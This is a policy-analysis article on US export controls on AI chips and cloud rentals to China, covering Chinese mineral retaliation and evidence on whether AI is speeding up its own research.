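Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American policy treats chips as a permanent chokepoint when they no longer are one. Growing demand makes smuggling more profitable and the controls harder to enforce. Developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and cheaper ways to run them. The benefits of AI also depend more and more on how widely a country uses it, often through small models that don't need the best chips. PLA procurement records partly support the last point, since many of the units in them want small, specialized systems they can test cheaply.

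The argument about algorithms is less persuasive. Better methods help China reach a fixed level of capability, but they don't close the gap with the United States, because American developers can use them too. Algorithms also haven't made chips unimportant, or Tencent's president would not have warned investors about delays to its next models.

Chatham House wants governments to combine three controls: thresholds for computing power, checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and limits on who may query the models, what they may ask and how many queries they may make. Getting around all three would be much harder than getting around one. Customer checks are therefore part of its solution, though it thinks they will have gaps unless allied countries adopt common rules.

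That cooperation will be hard to get while American policy keeps changing. Chatham House calls the combination of Trump's looser limits on chip sales and Congress's push for tighter controls "the worst of both worlds", because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan can't plan around it. Chatham House's proposed limits on using models also have a large gap. A government can make Anthropic or OpenAI screen questions, but a PLA unit can avoid that screening by running DeepSeek on its own server.

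### Keeping the restriction in reserve

In May 2026, before the new rule, Tan set out the case for leaving rentals alone for now. Washington could cut off rented computing power quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but it could do so "only once". If it acted too early, it would gain a little time but lose the ability to threaten a cutoff, which might be more useful in a crisis. Chinese companies would move to domestic chips, leaving the next administration with nothing to cut off.

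"Only once" is somewhat too strong, because BIS can still grant licenses, refuse them or change the threshold. But the H20 chip illustrates Tan's worry. Washington restored access to it by lifting its ban within months, but restoring China's dependence on US chips is harder, because Beijing has since pressed its companies to buy Chinese ones.

Waiting also has drawbacks, because every month of access lets Chinese developers train better models, and the threat of a cutoff weakens as Huawei produces more chips. A cutoff would also be of limited use in a war. The PLA is unlikely to run secret systems on foreign servers, and models that China has already trained would keep working. A sudden cutoff would hurt civilian developers and the next generation of models, but that harm might come too late to affect the fighting.

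The other reason to allow rentals is that American intelligence agencies may be able to watch them. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US government can collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners outside the country, and it might learn what Chinese developers are training and how well the training is going. Nobody outside the government knows how much it learns this way, and Tan calls the value of the intelligence an open question.

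The argument is strongest for data centers in the United States, where the government has the most legal and practical power to collect information. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies rent in other countries. The November rule may have accidentally given the intelligence agencies an opportunity, since it covers Malaysia but not Virginia. ChinaTalk raises the possibility that Chinese developers will now rent large numbers of chips in Virginia, which would let them keep their computing power but make them much easier to watch. ChinaTalk expects officials to close this gap, and the provisions now in the defense bill would do so if they become law. The administration would first have to decide whether it would rather delay these developers or know what they are doing.

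### What retaliation could cost

China can also withhold things the United States needs. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for new American chip controls. The Straits Times cites US government estimates that China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and 36 percent of its mined antimony. Both go into semiconductors and military equipment.

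China's control over rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, is a greater threat. Tan says China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets and calls them crucial to the American defense industry. China began controlling exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs. It tightened the controls that October, after Washington extended its own export restrictions to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms on its lists. The two governments then agreed to a truce, and Washington suspended the ownership rule.

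That outcome is a problem for anyone who expects the controls to last. Beijing made the ownership rule too damaging to keep, even though Chinese engineers had not found a way around it. So far it has only threatened to do the same with the rule on rentals. On November 24 it extended its pause on the minerals ban to January 27, 2027, and the truce on tariffs and rare earths lasts until January 10. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that new rare-earth controls would end the truce, and that Beijing's best hope of stopping further American restrictions was Trump himself.

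The pause does not help the Pentagon much because a separate ban on exports to American military users is still in force, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). If Chinese retaliation made magnets scarcer and delayed American missiles or aircraft, restrictions meant to slow the PLA would also slow the American military. No public estimate compares the two delays.

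Like Washington in Tan's account, Beijing can't keep using its supply advantage without encouraging others to find new suppliers. In November, Trump promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce dependence on any single foreign supplier of minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. New mines and processing plants take years to build, though, so Beijing can still do a lot of damage if the truce ends in January.

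### Why beliefs about the pace of AI matter

Whether a delay of a few months justifies these drawbacks depends partly on how fast AI is improving. If AI improves gradually, it matters how long a control lasts, because China would have time to build more factories, improve Huawei's software and perhaps get its own EUV machines after 2030. A control that stopped working by then would have achieved little. But if AI is about to speed up its own development, the next two or three years could matter more than the following ten, and a control might be valuable even if it failed in 2030.

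Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one, and the American developer builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. During the six months the Chinese developer needs to build a similar model, the American developer makes as much progress as it used to make in 12. Once both are working at double speed, the Chinese developer is still six months behind, but the difference between their models has doubled.

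The lag in months would also grow if the Chinese developer had too few chips to run as many AI researchers. Chip controls would then slow China in two ways, by reducing the number of models it can train and the amount of AI labor it can use to improve them.

In autumn 2026 two leading American developers produced contrasting evidence on whether this is happening. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the estimate from test scores at 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According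 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but called that figure very uncertain.

METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times. Its test scores come from tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

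In its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. The Russian-language article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI was writing more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but people still had to correct about 88 percent of the changes. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test. Google DeepMind attributed the model's above-trend results to more investment and computing power.

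The two findings are closer than they look. Google DeepMind's internal index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30 percent faster than the earlier 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant and could be chance, but it could also be a real acceleration at the low end of METR's range. Anthropic may also be further along, since METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

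The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months but said it was not confident about this.

But faster progress would not automatically give the American military a larger lead. Chinese developers could copy answers from better American models or try to steal their weights, and ChinaTalk raises the possibility that losing rented chips will encourage more theft. Both militaries would still have to buy secure servers, test new systems and train people to use them. A large lead in research would change the military balance only if the Pentagon could start using the new models before China caught up.

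Several of the companies most vocal on these questions have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales when the US government restricts chips, and operators of foreign data centers lose Chinese customers. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back, and it was preparing to go public when METR published its findings. A reputation for fast progress could help the share sale, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

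Google both develops models and sells computing power, so it has interests on both sides. Chinese chipmakers benefit from the American restrictions. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak it was "great news for them" to have the whole Chinese market to themselves.

### What to expect in the next few years

The competing views lead to different expectations about the period to about 2029.

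| View | Expected by about 2029 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting advantage from restricting tools, chips and cloud | Chinese models fall further behind as training runs grow to millions of chips | Chinese developers match American models on domestic chips |
| Delay that buys the Pentagon time | The PLA gets new AI tools somewhat later, and American forces have prepared for them | The PLA fields the tools while American projects are still waiting for servers |
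| Hardware policy that the technology has outgrown | The gap stays at a few months or closes, even with strict enforcement | The gap widens after Chinese companies lose rented chips |
| Restriction best kept in reserve | China switches to domestic chips faster, and Washington has less to bargain with | Beijing makes concessions to regain access |

DeepSeek's V5 should provide some of the earliest evidence. If DeepSeek trains it mainly on Huawei's chips and it comes close to the best American models, a lasting advantage will look much less likely. If the training fails or DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia again, China will look more dependent on foreign chips than the half-measure argument assumes.

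How to interpret the gap will also depend on the licenses that BIS grants after February 17. If most large Chinese tenants keep their chips, a steady gap in 2027 will be weak evidence about whether strict checks can work. If BIS refuses most licenses, the gap should widen in 2027 or 2028 unless algorithms and copying make up for the lost chips. A gap that widened and then shrank as Huawei's production grew would fit the half-measure argument, while one that kept growing into the 2030s would fit the case for a lasting advantage.
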